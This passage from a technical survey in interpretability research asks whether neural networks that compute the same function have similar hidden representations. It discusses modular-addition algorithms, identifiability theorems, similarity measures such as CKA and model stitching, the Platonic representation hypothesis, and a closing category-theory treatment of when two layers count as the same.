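The disorder might depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the evolved layer would also scramble its neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted the principal components of each layer, which looked only slightly more orderly than the neurons. They also varied the weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any rotation, and the contrast remained. These checks make a hidden rotation unlikely, but they don't rule out a general linear map. A more direct test would be to fit a linear map from each trained layer to the corresponding evolved layer and see whether it recovers the symmetric patterns.

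Another worry is that the layers are unusual, since they mix sine, Gaussian and other activation functions that the evolved network used. When Kumar and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same pictures, the hidden patterns looked more like skulls, but they had erratic fine detail that cancelled out in the final output.

The two networks also differ in several ways besides the optimization method. The evolved network grew from a small one, people selected its ancestors for their appearance, and symmetry arose long before the skull did. The trained network started at full size and had a single fixed target. That target was the evolved network's own output, a picture people had picked partly because they liked it, so a tidy solution was certain to exist for the evolved network. The results therefore don't show that gradient descent caused the difference in representations, and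 Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it did. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, produced much larger networks than the originals. This suggests the fixed target matters more than the optimization method.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find organized solutions to such tasks only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

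The most serious objection is that each network learned only one picture, so nothing in its data required it to treat symmetry as a general rule. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better by representing the symmetry once, and Kumar and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. Their evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate procedures. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from correct answers alone whether it has a single procedure or several that now all work.

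Even if the effect occurs only in small networks, it may matter for what they can learn next. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses pairs of networks with identical outputs to study how training on a new task damages performance on an old one. As its title indicates, the organized networks resist this damage. Training on a new task changes the weights, so two networks that compute the same function may respond to it differently.

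### Clock and Pizza

Pictures can easily show that two hidden layers differ, but it is harder to tell from them whether the networks use different methods. Methods can be described more precisely for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The networks placed the numbers around circles, and Zhong and colleagues argued that they then used two different algorithms.

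Suppose that the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is $360/59$ degrees or a whole multiple of it. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, as in the identity

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle, which requires only addition. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big) \cdot \Big(\cos \frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin \frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

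On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies between the centre and 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies between the centre and 9. Both pairs sum to 6 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line between 3 and 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, using two ReLU neurons to compute each one.

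A Pizza network needs several circles because averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, whose midpoint is close to the centre. With 59 numbers on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 0 and 29 is only 0.03 from the centre. On another circle that uses twice the angle, the two numbers almost coincide, and their midpoint is 0.999 from the centre.

The two algorithms are equivalent only in that they agree on the top answer. On each circle, the Clock's logit for an answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The Pizza's is approximately the same expression multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so the size of its logits depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the algorithms apart. They found Pizza in transformers whose attention gave both numbers equal weight, and Clock in some with ordinary attention. Small changes in the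 settings could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran both in parallel.

Two replies in 2025 disputed the contrast. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and combining a few circles leaves one.

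Two networks can have different hidden layers even if their circles jointly single out an answer in the same way. On the 12-hour face, an ideal Clock adds the angles and gives the pairs (2, 4) and (8, 10) the same hidden vector, while an ideal Pizza gives them opposite midpoints. The Clock and the Pizza are therefore two algorithms if a description of the algorithm includes these vectors, but one algorithm if it includes only how the circles jointly single out an answer.

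Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, denied that the trained networks differ in this way. Across hundreds of networks, they grouped all the neurons that belong to one circle and studied the shape formed by their joint activations. They concluded that networks with equal and with learned attention use the same algorithm and have topologically and geometrically equivalent representations. Their disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is empirical, so changing the definitions can't settle it. Equivalence of shape is a looser standard than equality of vectors, so individual neurons could still differ between networks that meet it.

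### When the rest of the network preserves distances

The examples so far suggest that networks computing the same function can have very different hidden layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that limits this freedom. The theorem treats a network as an encoder $f$, which computes the hidden vector, followed by a decoder $g$, which turns that vector into the output. If two networks have equal outputs and neither decoder stretches or squeezes distances much, their hidden vectors must be almost the same up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or translation).

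The condition on the decoder is that it is locally bi-Lipschitz. For some number $L$, any two nearby hidden vectors $z$ and $z'$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z - z'\| \ \le\ \|g(z) - g(z')\| \ \le\ (1+L)\,\|z - z'\|$$

If $L = 0.1$, the decoder can lengthen a short distance by at most 10 per cent and shorten it by at most about 9 per cent. The theorem also requires the decoder to be smooth and to give different outputs for different hidden vectors. The hidden vectors must fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

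The proof follows a hidden vector from one network to the other. Equal outputs mean that $g(f(x)) = g'(f'(x))$, so $f'(x) = T(f(x))$, where $T$ applies the first decoder and then reverses the second. Each step changes short distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, so $T$ changes them by at most $(1+L)^2$. Convexity extends this to long distances, since we can add up short steps along a straight line. An older theorem in geometry states that a map which nearly preserves all distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly, and in ordinary space the latter is a rigid motion. The largest remaining error is at most

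$$c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\ \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two hidden vectors and $c_D$ depends only on their dimension $D$.

The match is exact when $L = 0$, but the guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows. In three dimensions $c_D$ is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than $\Delta$ only if $L$ is below about 0.0014. A decoder that changes distances by 1 per cent is outside that range.

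The experiments suggest that the relationship holds even where the bound is too loose to be useful. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on handwritten digits. The decoders had three layers with length-preserving weight matrices, each followed by a version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. This limits the stretching factor $1 + L$ to $1/\alpha^3$, which is 8 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.9$. As the decoders came closer to preserving distances, the hidden layers of each pair came closer to matching after a rigid motion. The theorem predicts this trend, although even a factor of 1.4 is far too large for its bound to be useful.

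Nelson and colleagues also aligned pairs of existing models that differed only in their training run. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the average error was 0.219 of the largest distance after the best reordering of the neurons, 0.150 after the best rigid motion with a change of scale, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. In both cases, the rigid motion with rescaling achieved about four fifths of the linear map's improvement over reordering. But they acknowledge that the bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to test in real models, so these results don't show that the condition explains the match. They argue that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

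Their extension to the middle layers of language models and classifiers needs a further condition, because it treats the final hidden vector as the output, and equal probabilities determine that vector only up to an invertible linear map. If the layers in between did nothing, $L$ would be 0 and the theorem would wrongly imply that the middle layers can differ only by a rigid motion. Unless something else restricts the linear map, we can expect at most a nearly linear match in the middle layers.

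The skull networks violate the bi-Lipschitz condition. A pixel and its mirror image have nearly the same colour, but their hidden vectors in the trained network differ, so the later layers must shrink the distance between those vectors almost to zero. The hidden vectors also form a curved surface, since they depend on only two coordinates, and a curved surface isn't convex.

The Pizza algorithm's absolute-value step violates the one-to-one condition because it gives opposite midpoints the same result. There are also only 3,481 pairs of input numbers modulo 59, so the hidden vectors are isolated points and can't fill a convex region.

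A linear network's readout can fail to preserve distances between hidden vectors in two ways. The readout $(1, 0)$ gives the same output for hidden vectors that differ only in $x_2$. In the three-weight network, a readout weight of $c = 0.5$ halves every distance and $c = 2$ doubles it. Only $c = \pm 1$, with a hidden activation of $\pm 4$ for the training input, preserves distances exactly. A penalty on the norm selects a hidden activation of $\pm 2$ instead, which makes the hidden layer unique up to sign even though the readout doesn't preserve distances.

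## Do separately trained networks end up with similar representations in practice?

Theorems and constructed examples show which hidden layers are compatible with a given behaviour, but not which ones training tends to produce. Researchers have compared many separately trained networks, and most pairs have representations far more similar than unrelated activations would be, though how similar depends on the measure. Most of these networks also share data, an architecture or a training method, so their similar behaviour may not be why their representations are similar.

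### Four measures of agreement

All the common measures of representational similarity start from two networks' activations for the same or matching inputs. They differ in which changes to the activations leave the score the same.

Canonical correlation, which Nielsen and colleagues used, is unaffected by any invertible affine map. Roeder and colleagues explain that most of the variation in a layer tends to lie in a few directions, and that noise in the other directions can produce spuriously high correlations. A variant called SVCCA therefore keeps only the directions of greatest variance before computing the correlations. Stretching a layer can change which directions have the greatest variance, so some invertible linear maps affect SVCCA.

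Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. In its linear version, we subtract each neuron's mean activation and compute the dot products between all pairs of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the resulting tables for the two networks, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotations, reflections, translations and a common change of scale leave CKA unchanged, but other linear maps generally don't.

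Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest to each other. For each input, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and compute the fraction that appear in both lists, then average over the inputs. Any change to the representations that preserves these lists, including many nonlinear distortions, also preserves the score.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) writes the stitched network as $g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$, where $f_{\le i}$ is the early part of one network, $g_{>j}$ is the later part of the other, and $T$ is a small connecting layer. Researchers freeze both networks, train only $T$, and measure the stitched network's accuracy. If $T$ is affine, stitching does not detect differences between representations that an invertible affine map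 can remove, or differences that the later layers discard.

Suppose one network represents four inputs as the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and another represents them as the same vectors with the first coordinate multiplied by 10.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Invertible affine maps | 1 |
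| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections, translations, common scaling | 0.71 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k = 2$ | Anything that preserves the neighbour lists | 0.75 |
| Stitching with an affine layer | Invertible affine maps, and differences that later layers discard | No loss of accuracy |

### An early dispute about sameness of content

Philosophers were interested in such measures well before interpretability researchers were. Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a mental state depends on its position in a space of neural activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to say when two different networks represent the same thing. In 2000, Laakso and Cottrell replied that we should compare the distances between activations, which works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. They trained networks on the same categorization task, with different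 input encodings and different numbers of hidden neurons, and found similar hidden representations.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure, such as similar distances between representations, isn't enough to show that two models represent the same features of the world.

### Testing for linear agreement

Roeder and colleagues tested whether training brings final hidden vectors closer to the linear relation in their theorem. They began with a task that meets the theorem's assumptions: classifying points from a two-dimensional normal distribution into 18 classes by angle. They trained one network on this task, then trained two new networks, with the same architecture but different random starting weights, on its predictions. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned the new networks' representations almost perfectly.

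They also tried a harder task with CIFAR-10 photographs. Given a patch from the top half of an image, a network had to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same image among a set of distractors. The canonical correlation between pairs of networks increased with training time, with the amount of data, and with the width of the hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 neurons. (The CIFAR-10 classifiers that disagreed in the experiments of Nielsen and colleagues had much smaller representations.)

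Finally, they used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers agreed much more than three earlier layers did, which fits the theorem, since it covers only the last layer. But the four models learned from the same text, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them because their final vectors have different widths. More data and wider layers usually improve a network's predictions, so the CIFAR-10 trends are consistent with closer behaviour causing closer representations, but other effects of data and width could also explain them.

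### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. They measured how much the ten nearest neighbours of each image overlapped with those of its caption. They compared every pair of layers and reported the best match. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely.

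A vision model and a language model take different inputs, so they can't be behaviourally equivalent. If their representations agree, something other than equivalence must explain it, perhaps the structure of the data.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that raw similarity scores can increase with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. One cause is layer width. Two tables of independent random numbers, each covering 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, have a linear CKA of about 0.5, which rises to about 0.89 with eight times as many neurons. Width does not affect the chance level of neighbour overlap, which is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs. Depth can also raise scores, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare and the best of many comparisons tends to be high by chance. Two networks with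 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, recompute the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. They then rescale the original score so that the 95th percentile of these chance scores becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1. If that 95th percentile is 0.5, an original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

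They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some global convergence.

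*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two distinctions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also increased with capability after correction. Giving less credit to shared links whose lengths differed weakened the trend for both overlap measures.

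The result suggests that distances matter more than scale, but the tree also reflects local structure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. So some of the agreement between trees must be the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues had already found.

### Larger collections of images

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute how much even the neighbour overlap shows. With only 1,024 images, two models may agree on a picture's neighbours because the set contains no closer matches. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to captions about the same make of car.

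One test compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model, by measuring what share of an item's ten nearest neighbours was the same in both. With 1,024 candidates, this overlap was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 for chance. With 15 million candidates, it was 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable, so these models do share coarse categories.

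Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend Huh and colleagues reported. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by tests of language prediction and common sense. On harder tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models scored better without matching DINOv2 more closely.

Researchers still interpret these results differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the representations converge to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains part of the disagreement by ranking the criteria for convergence from weak to strong. The hypothesis claims convergence by the strongest criterion, but most of the evidence for it uses neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

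Agreement within one kind of data is more relevant to networks that do the same job. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from the same class, the models' similarity rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. These models probably learned from much of the same internet text, so we can't attribute the high correlations to behaviour alone.

### Translating between text-embedding models

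A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a system that translates one such model's vectors into another's. It was trained without information about which vectors came from the same text.

The system converts vectors from either model into a shared intermediate form and then into the other model's space. Training rewards it for returning a vector to its starting point after a round trip and producing vectors that another network can't distinguish from genuine ones. Neither reward alone would be enough. For example, a system that swapped the vectors for "cat" and "truck" in one direction and swapped them back in the other would pass the round-trip test. The translated vectors were close to the second model's own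 vectors for the same texts. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses linear maps for the same purpose.

For vec2vec to work, the two models' clouds of vectors must have similar, irregular shapes. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well, and there would be no way to identify the right one. An embedding model's vectors are its output, so vec2vec's success is evidence of strong geometric similarity between outputs, not between hidden layers. Training explicitly pushes texts with related meanings together, so two models that do this well must, to some extent, place the same texts close together.

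### Comparing the geometry of outputs

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compares language models in a way that doesn't depend on hidden coordinates at all. Take two texts, and let $p$ and $q$ be a model's probabilities for the next token after each. The Fisher-Rao distance between them is

$$2 \arccos \sum_y \sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}$$

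The distance between two texts is 0 if their next-token probabilities are identical and $\pi$ if no token that can follow one text can follow the other. Picozzi computed these distances for many pairs of texts and checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order.

The rank correlation averaged 0.88 across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of network. When Picozzi used distances between hidden vectors instead, the correlation was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for last layers. This is compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, where last layers agreed more than earlier ones, because the linear identifiability theorem doesn't fix distances in the last layer. SVCCA can compensate for much of the linear difference between two networks' last layers, but a direct comparison of distances can't.

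The 0.88 describes behaviour, since anyone with access to the probabilities could calculate it. It shows that the models treat similar texts as similar when predicting the next token. The lower figures show that the models' hidden vectors agree less, at least by this measure.

Picozzi also ran a controlled experiment with eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally unpredictable, but had different rules for which token follows which. Output geometry was nearly the same across architectures when the models learned the same language, but it differed between languages even when the architecture was the same. The experiment cleanly separates the effects of data and architecture, but its result is not surprising, because any model that predicts a language accurately must reproduce its probabilities, and the output geometry depends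 only on those.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that successful stitching is not better evidence of similar hidden layers, even though one network works with the other's activations. They successfully stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched networks trained for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data to classifiers trained on handwritten digits or photographs. Even random noise worked, provided it formed clusters.

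Stitching can succeed even when the first network's representation contains only the label. Suppose we replace that network's early layers with a rule that maps all images of the same digit to one random point in a 20-dimensional space, then adds a little noise. An affine map can send ten such points to any ten targets, so the connecting layer can send each point to a place that the receiving network classifies as the correct digit. The stitched network then classifies perfectly without receiving any information about strokes or loops.

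The same problem can arise with real networks. If one network recognizes cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them, both will group the cow photographs together as long as every cow stands on grass. A connecting layer can match the groups, and the difference would show only in a photograph of a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Smith and Marcu, 2024) had already argued from similar experiments that two models can make the same predictions while representing very different information.

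*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to the standard method overlooking each model's invariances, which are the input changes that don't affect the model's activations. In the example, changing the background would affect one network's activations but not the other's.

How researchers train the connecting layer also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes between training it to solve the task and fitting it directly to the receiving network's activations. Direct fitting is harder to achieve using only label information, because two photographs of cows share a label but usually produce different activations. High similarity between layers helps stitching, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network by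 a measure related to CKA. However, the experiments with noise show that successful stitching does not imply high similarity.

### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks solve a task by the same method, and try to answer without describing that method. They treat two descriptions of a method as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

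The test creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's hidden layers are closer, up to linear maps, to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the networks use the same method, each should be closer about half the time. Each round makes one comparison for each network, so ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score, called congruity, is 1 if a network's own variant is closer in 10 of the 20, 0.5 if it is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

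Sun and Toneva first tested networks whose algorithms they already knew. Each network receives ten numbers and must decide whether they include every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer by hand for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

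Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The hidden layers therefore reflected the algorithm, even though the networks behaved nearly the same. Sun and Toneva chose the algorithms themselves, so these networks don't show what training would produce.

They then compared trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit (the part of a network that produces a given behaviour) for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. There were exceptions, such as an unexplained similarity between the smallest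 Pythia model and the medium-sized GPT-2.

This approach could let researchers study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But someone has to find the circuit first, because the test requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. The comparison between families is also confounded because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training text and architecture. Either difference could make their hidden layers less similar even if both models used the same method.

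Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2's next-token predictions with its method for naming parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and clearly higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar.

### What could explain the agreement?

Networks can have similar hidden layers even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that two untrained vision networks with the same architecture shared 83 per cent of their nearest neighbours on average, while untrained networks from different families shared about 54 per cent. A likely reason is that random layers roughly preserve the similarities between inputs, so images with similar pixels get similar activations.

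Architecture could account for much of the measured agreement. But trained vision networks shared only about 19 per cent of their neighbours with untrained ones, so training replaces most of the initial structure. Where trained networks agree strongly on neighbours, most of that agreement must have come from training.

For trained networks, architecture may influence representational similarity more than the source of the data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text from left to right with one that reads in both directions. The first three had higher CKA with each other than with the fourth, although different organizations had trained them on different data. Neighbour overlap didn't show this pattern. The fourth model also had a different training objective.

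The order of training can also affect a network's final representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks that started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then had the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, their CKA in the two layers that Mutlu compared averaged only 0.86. In a longer run with five pairs, it was 0.81 after 50,000 training steps. The networks still disagreed on about 3 per cent of the test images, so they were not behaviourally equivalent. Measuring the CKA of pairs that differ only in the random order of their training images would also help show how much of the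 difference comes from the order of the digits.

Behaviour probably contributes too, at least in the final layer, as the distillation experiments of Nielsen and colleagues suggest. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to vary a network's behaviour independently of its data, architecture and training. Picozzi's artificial languages don't quite do this, because changing the language changes both a model's data and its behaviour. An experiment could instead start with a teacher network that names the species of birds in photographs. One group of students could learn to match the teacher's logits, but with a different architecture, different starting weights and photographs the teacher never saw. Another group could have the teacher's architecture, starting weights and photographs, but learn to name the background colour.

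Equal behaviour would be the stronger influence if the species students' hidden layers resembled the teacher's more closely than the colour students' did, and the shared background would be if the colour students' layers were closer. Changing the architecture, starting weights and photographs one at a time would show how much each contributes. The researchers would need to compare the species students' logits with the teacher's on new photographs, because equal accuracy doesn't show that the outputs match. They would also need untrained networks of each architecture as a baseline.

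## What does a categorical description of a network leave undetermined?

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by the maps between them. We first choose which maps to allow, and this choice settles which changes to a representation we ignore. A categorical description can determine a hidden layer "up to isomorphism", but how much of the layer this fixes depends entirely on the maps we chose.

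### Categories and isomorphisms

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and an arrow from $Y$ to $Z$ must combine into an arrow from $X$ to $Z$. Combining three arrows in a row must give the same result whichever neighbouring pair we combine first. Each object also needs an identity arrow, which changes nothing when combined with another arrow.

A category's objects can be anything. In *Notes on Category Theory*, Perrone (2019) uses prices, with one arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever $x$ costs no more than $y$. Other categories have sets as objects and all functions between them as arrows, or vector spaces as objects and linear maps as arrows. In *Freedom Is All You Need*, Bushelli and Pascoe (2026) treat neural networks as arrows. Their objects are the spaces $\mathbb{R}^n$, and an arrow from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$ is a ReLU network with $n$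 inputs and $m$ outputs. Composing two arrows means feeding the first network's output into the second.

An arrow $f: X \to Y$ is an isomorphism if there is an arrow $g: Y \to X$ such that $g \circ f$ and $f \circ g$ are both identities, and $X$ and $Y$ are then called isomorphic. In the price category, a lamp and a coat are isomorphic if they cost the same. Two sets are isomorphic if they have equally many elements, so a line and a plane are isomorphic as sets. They are not isomorphic as vector spaces, because the only arrows allowed there are linear maps, and no linear map from the plane to the line has an inverse.

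### Functors and equivalences

A functor translates one category into another by sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows, while preserving identity arrows and the way arrows combine. One of Bushelli and Pascoe's examples is the "forgetful" functor, which sends each vector space to the same set of points with only its notion of continuity, and each linear map to the same map, treated only as continuous. After this translation, we can no longer tell which point is the sum of two others.

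An equivalence of categories is a functor that another functor undoes up to isomorphism. Applying one and then the other takes each object to an isomorphic object, not necessarily the same one, in a way that is compatible with the arrows. *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (2011) includes an exercise to show that every category is equivalent to its skeleton, which keeps only one object from each group of isomorphic ones. In the price category, the skeleton has one item at each price. An equivalence therefore preserves the pattern of arrows but not necessarily the number of objects.

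### The Yoneda lemma

The Yoneda lemma is the main reason to expect a description by arrows to be complete. It implies that the arrows into an object determine the object up to isomorphism. In the price category, for example, if every item that costs no more than the lamp also costs no more than the coat, and vice versa, then the lamp and the coat have the same price.

Suppose that for every object $Z$ the arrows from $Z$ to $X$ correspond one to one with the arrows from $Z$ to $Y$, and that the correspondence respects composition: if $h$ corresponds to $h'$, then $h \circ k$ corresponds to $h' \circ k$ for every $k$. The identity arrow of $X$ corresponds to some arrow $f: X \to Y$, so every arrow $h$ into $X$ corresponds to $f \circ h$. Let $g: Y \to X$ be the arrow that corresponds to the identity of $Y$. Since $g$ also corresponds to $f \circ g$, $f \circ g$ is the identity of $Y$. The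 same argument with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged shows that $g \circ f$ is the identity of $X$, so $X$ and $Y$ are isomorphic.

Counting the arrows into an object isn't enough to determine it up to isomorphism. Any nonzero finite-dimensional real vector space has as many linear maps into the line as into the plane, since both sets of maps are the same size as the set of real numbers. But no one-to-one matching of these maps respects composition, because such a matching would make the line and the plane isomorphic as vector spaces, which they are not.

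*Derived Categories* (2016) states a stronger form of the result that also covers relations between objects. The arrows from $X$ to $Y$ correspond one-to-one with the ways of converting arrows that end at $X$ to arrows that end at $Y$ that respect composition. *Succinct Representations for Concepts* (2023), which applies category theory to machine learning, concludes that the arrows capture "all the information of X", but this is true only of information that the chosen arrows can express. In the price category, for example, they can't distinguish a lamp from a coat.

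### Which hidden layers count as the same

The lemma applies whatever arrows we choose, so it can't determine which arrows are right for a neural network. The table shows what each choice allows for a layer with a single coordinate $t$.

| Maps we allow | What they leave undetermined | Example of a change that counts as no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | Any one-to-one relabelling of points | Swap the values 1 and 2 |
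| Continuous maps | Continuous deformation | $t \mapsto t^3$ |
| ReLU networks with no ReLU on the output | Bending into flat pieces | $t \mapsto t + \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ |
| Linear maps | Change of basis | $t \mapsto 5t$ |
| Distance-preserving maps that fix zero | Rotation and reflection | $t \mapsto -t$ |

If the category allows all functions between layers, its description doesn't determine even a layer's width, because a layer of one neuron and a layer of 4,096 have equally many possible real-valued activation vectors. If it allows only continuous functions, the description determines the width but not what a linear probe can decode from the layer.

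The Yoneda lemma also requires more information than the behaviour of two equivalent networks provides. Two layers of the same width have the same space of possible vectors, so the spaces are trivially isomorphic. To match the networks' representations, we need a single isomorphism $\varphi$ with $f'(x) = \varphi(f(x))$ for every input $x$, where $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ are their hidden vectors. The lemma would provide an isomorphism if we already knew how all the arrows into one layer correspond to all the arrows into the other. But the networks' behaviour gives us only one arrow, from inputs to outputs, which passes through the hidden layer but doesn't determine it. The networks with hidden vectors $(x_1, 0)$ and $(x_1, x_2)$ both compute $x_1$, yet no isomorphism in any row of the table relates their hidden vectors.

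### Equivalent categories with different dimensions

We can know every arrow in a category without knowing the dimensions of its objects. The standard example compares vector spaces over a field $k$, such as the real numbers, with modules over the 2-by-2 matrices with entries in $k$. A module is a vector space whose elements can be multiplied by these matrices as well as by numbers, according to the usual rules.

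To turn a vector space $V$ into such a module, take all pairs of vectors $(v_1, v_2)$ from $V$ and let the matrices act on them as they act on columns of numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a v_1 + b v_2 \\ c v_1 + d v_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A linear map $T$ from $V$ to $W$ becomes the map that sends $(v_1, v_2)$ to $(Tv_1, Tv_2)$. These are the only maps between the modules that respect multiplication by every matrix, so the arrows correspond one to one with the linear maps from $V$ to $W$. To go back, we multiply each pair by the matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which leaves the pairs $(v_1, 0)$, a copy of $V$. Every module over these matrices is isomorphic to a module of pairs built from some $V$, so the two categories are equivalent.

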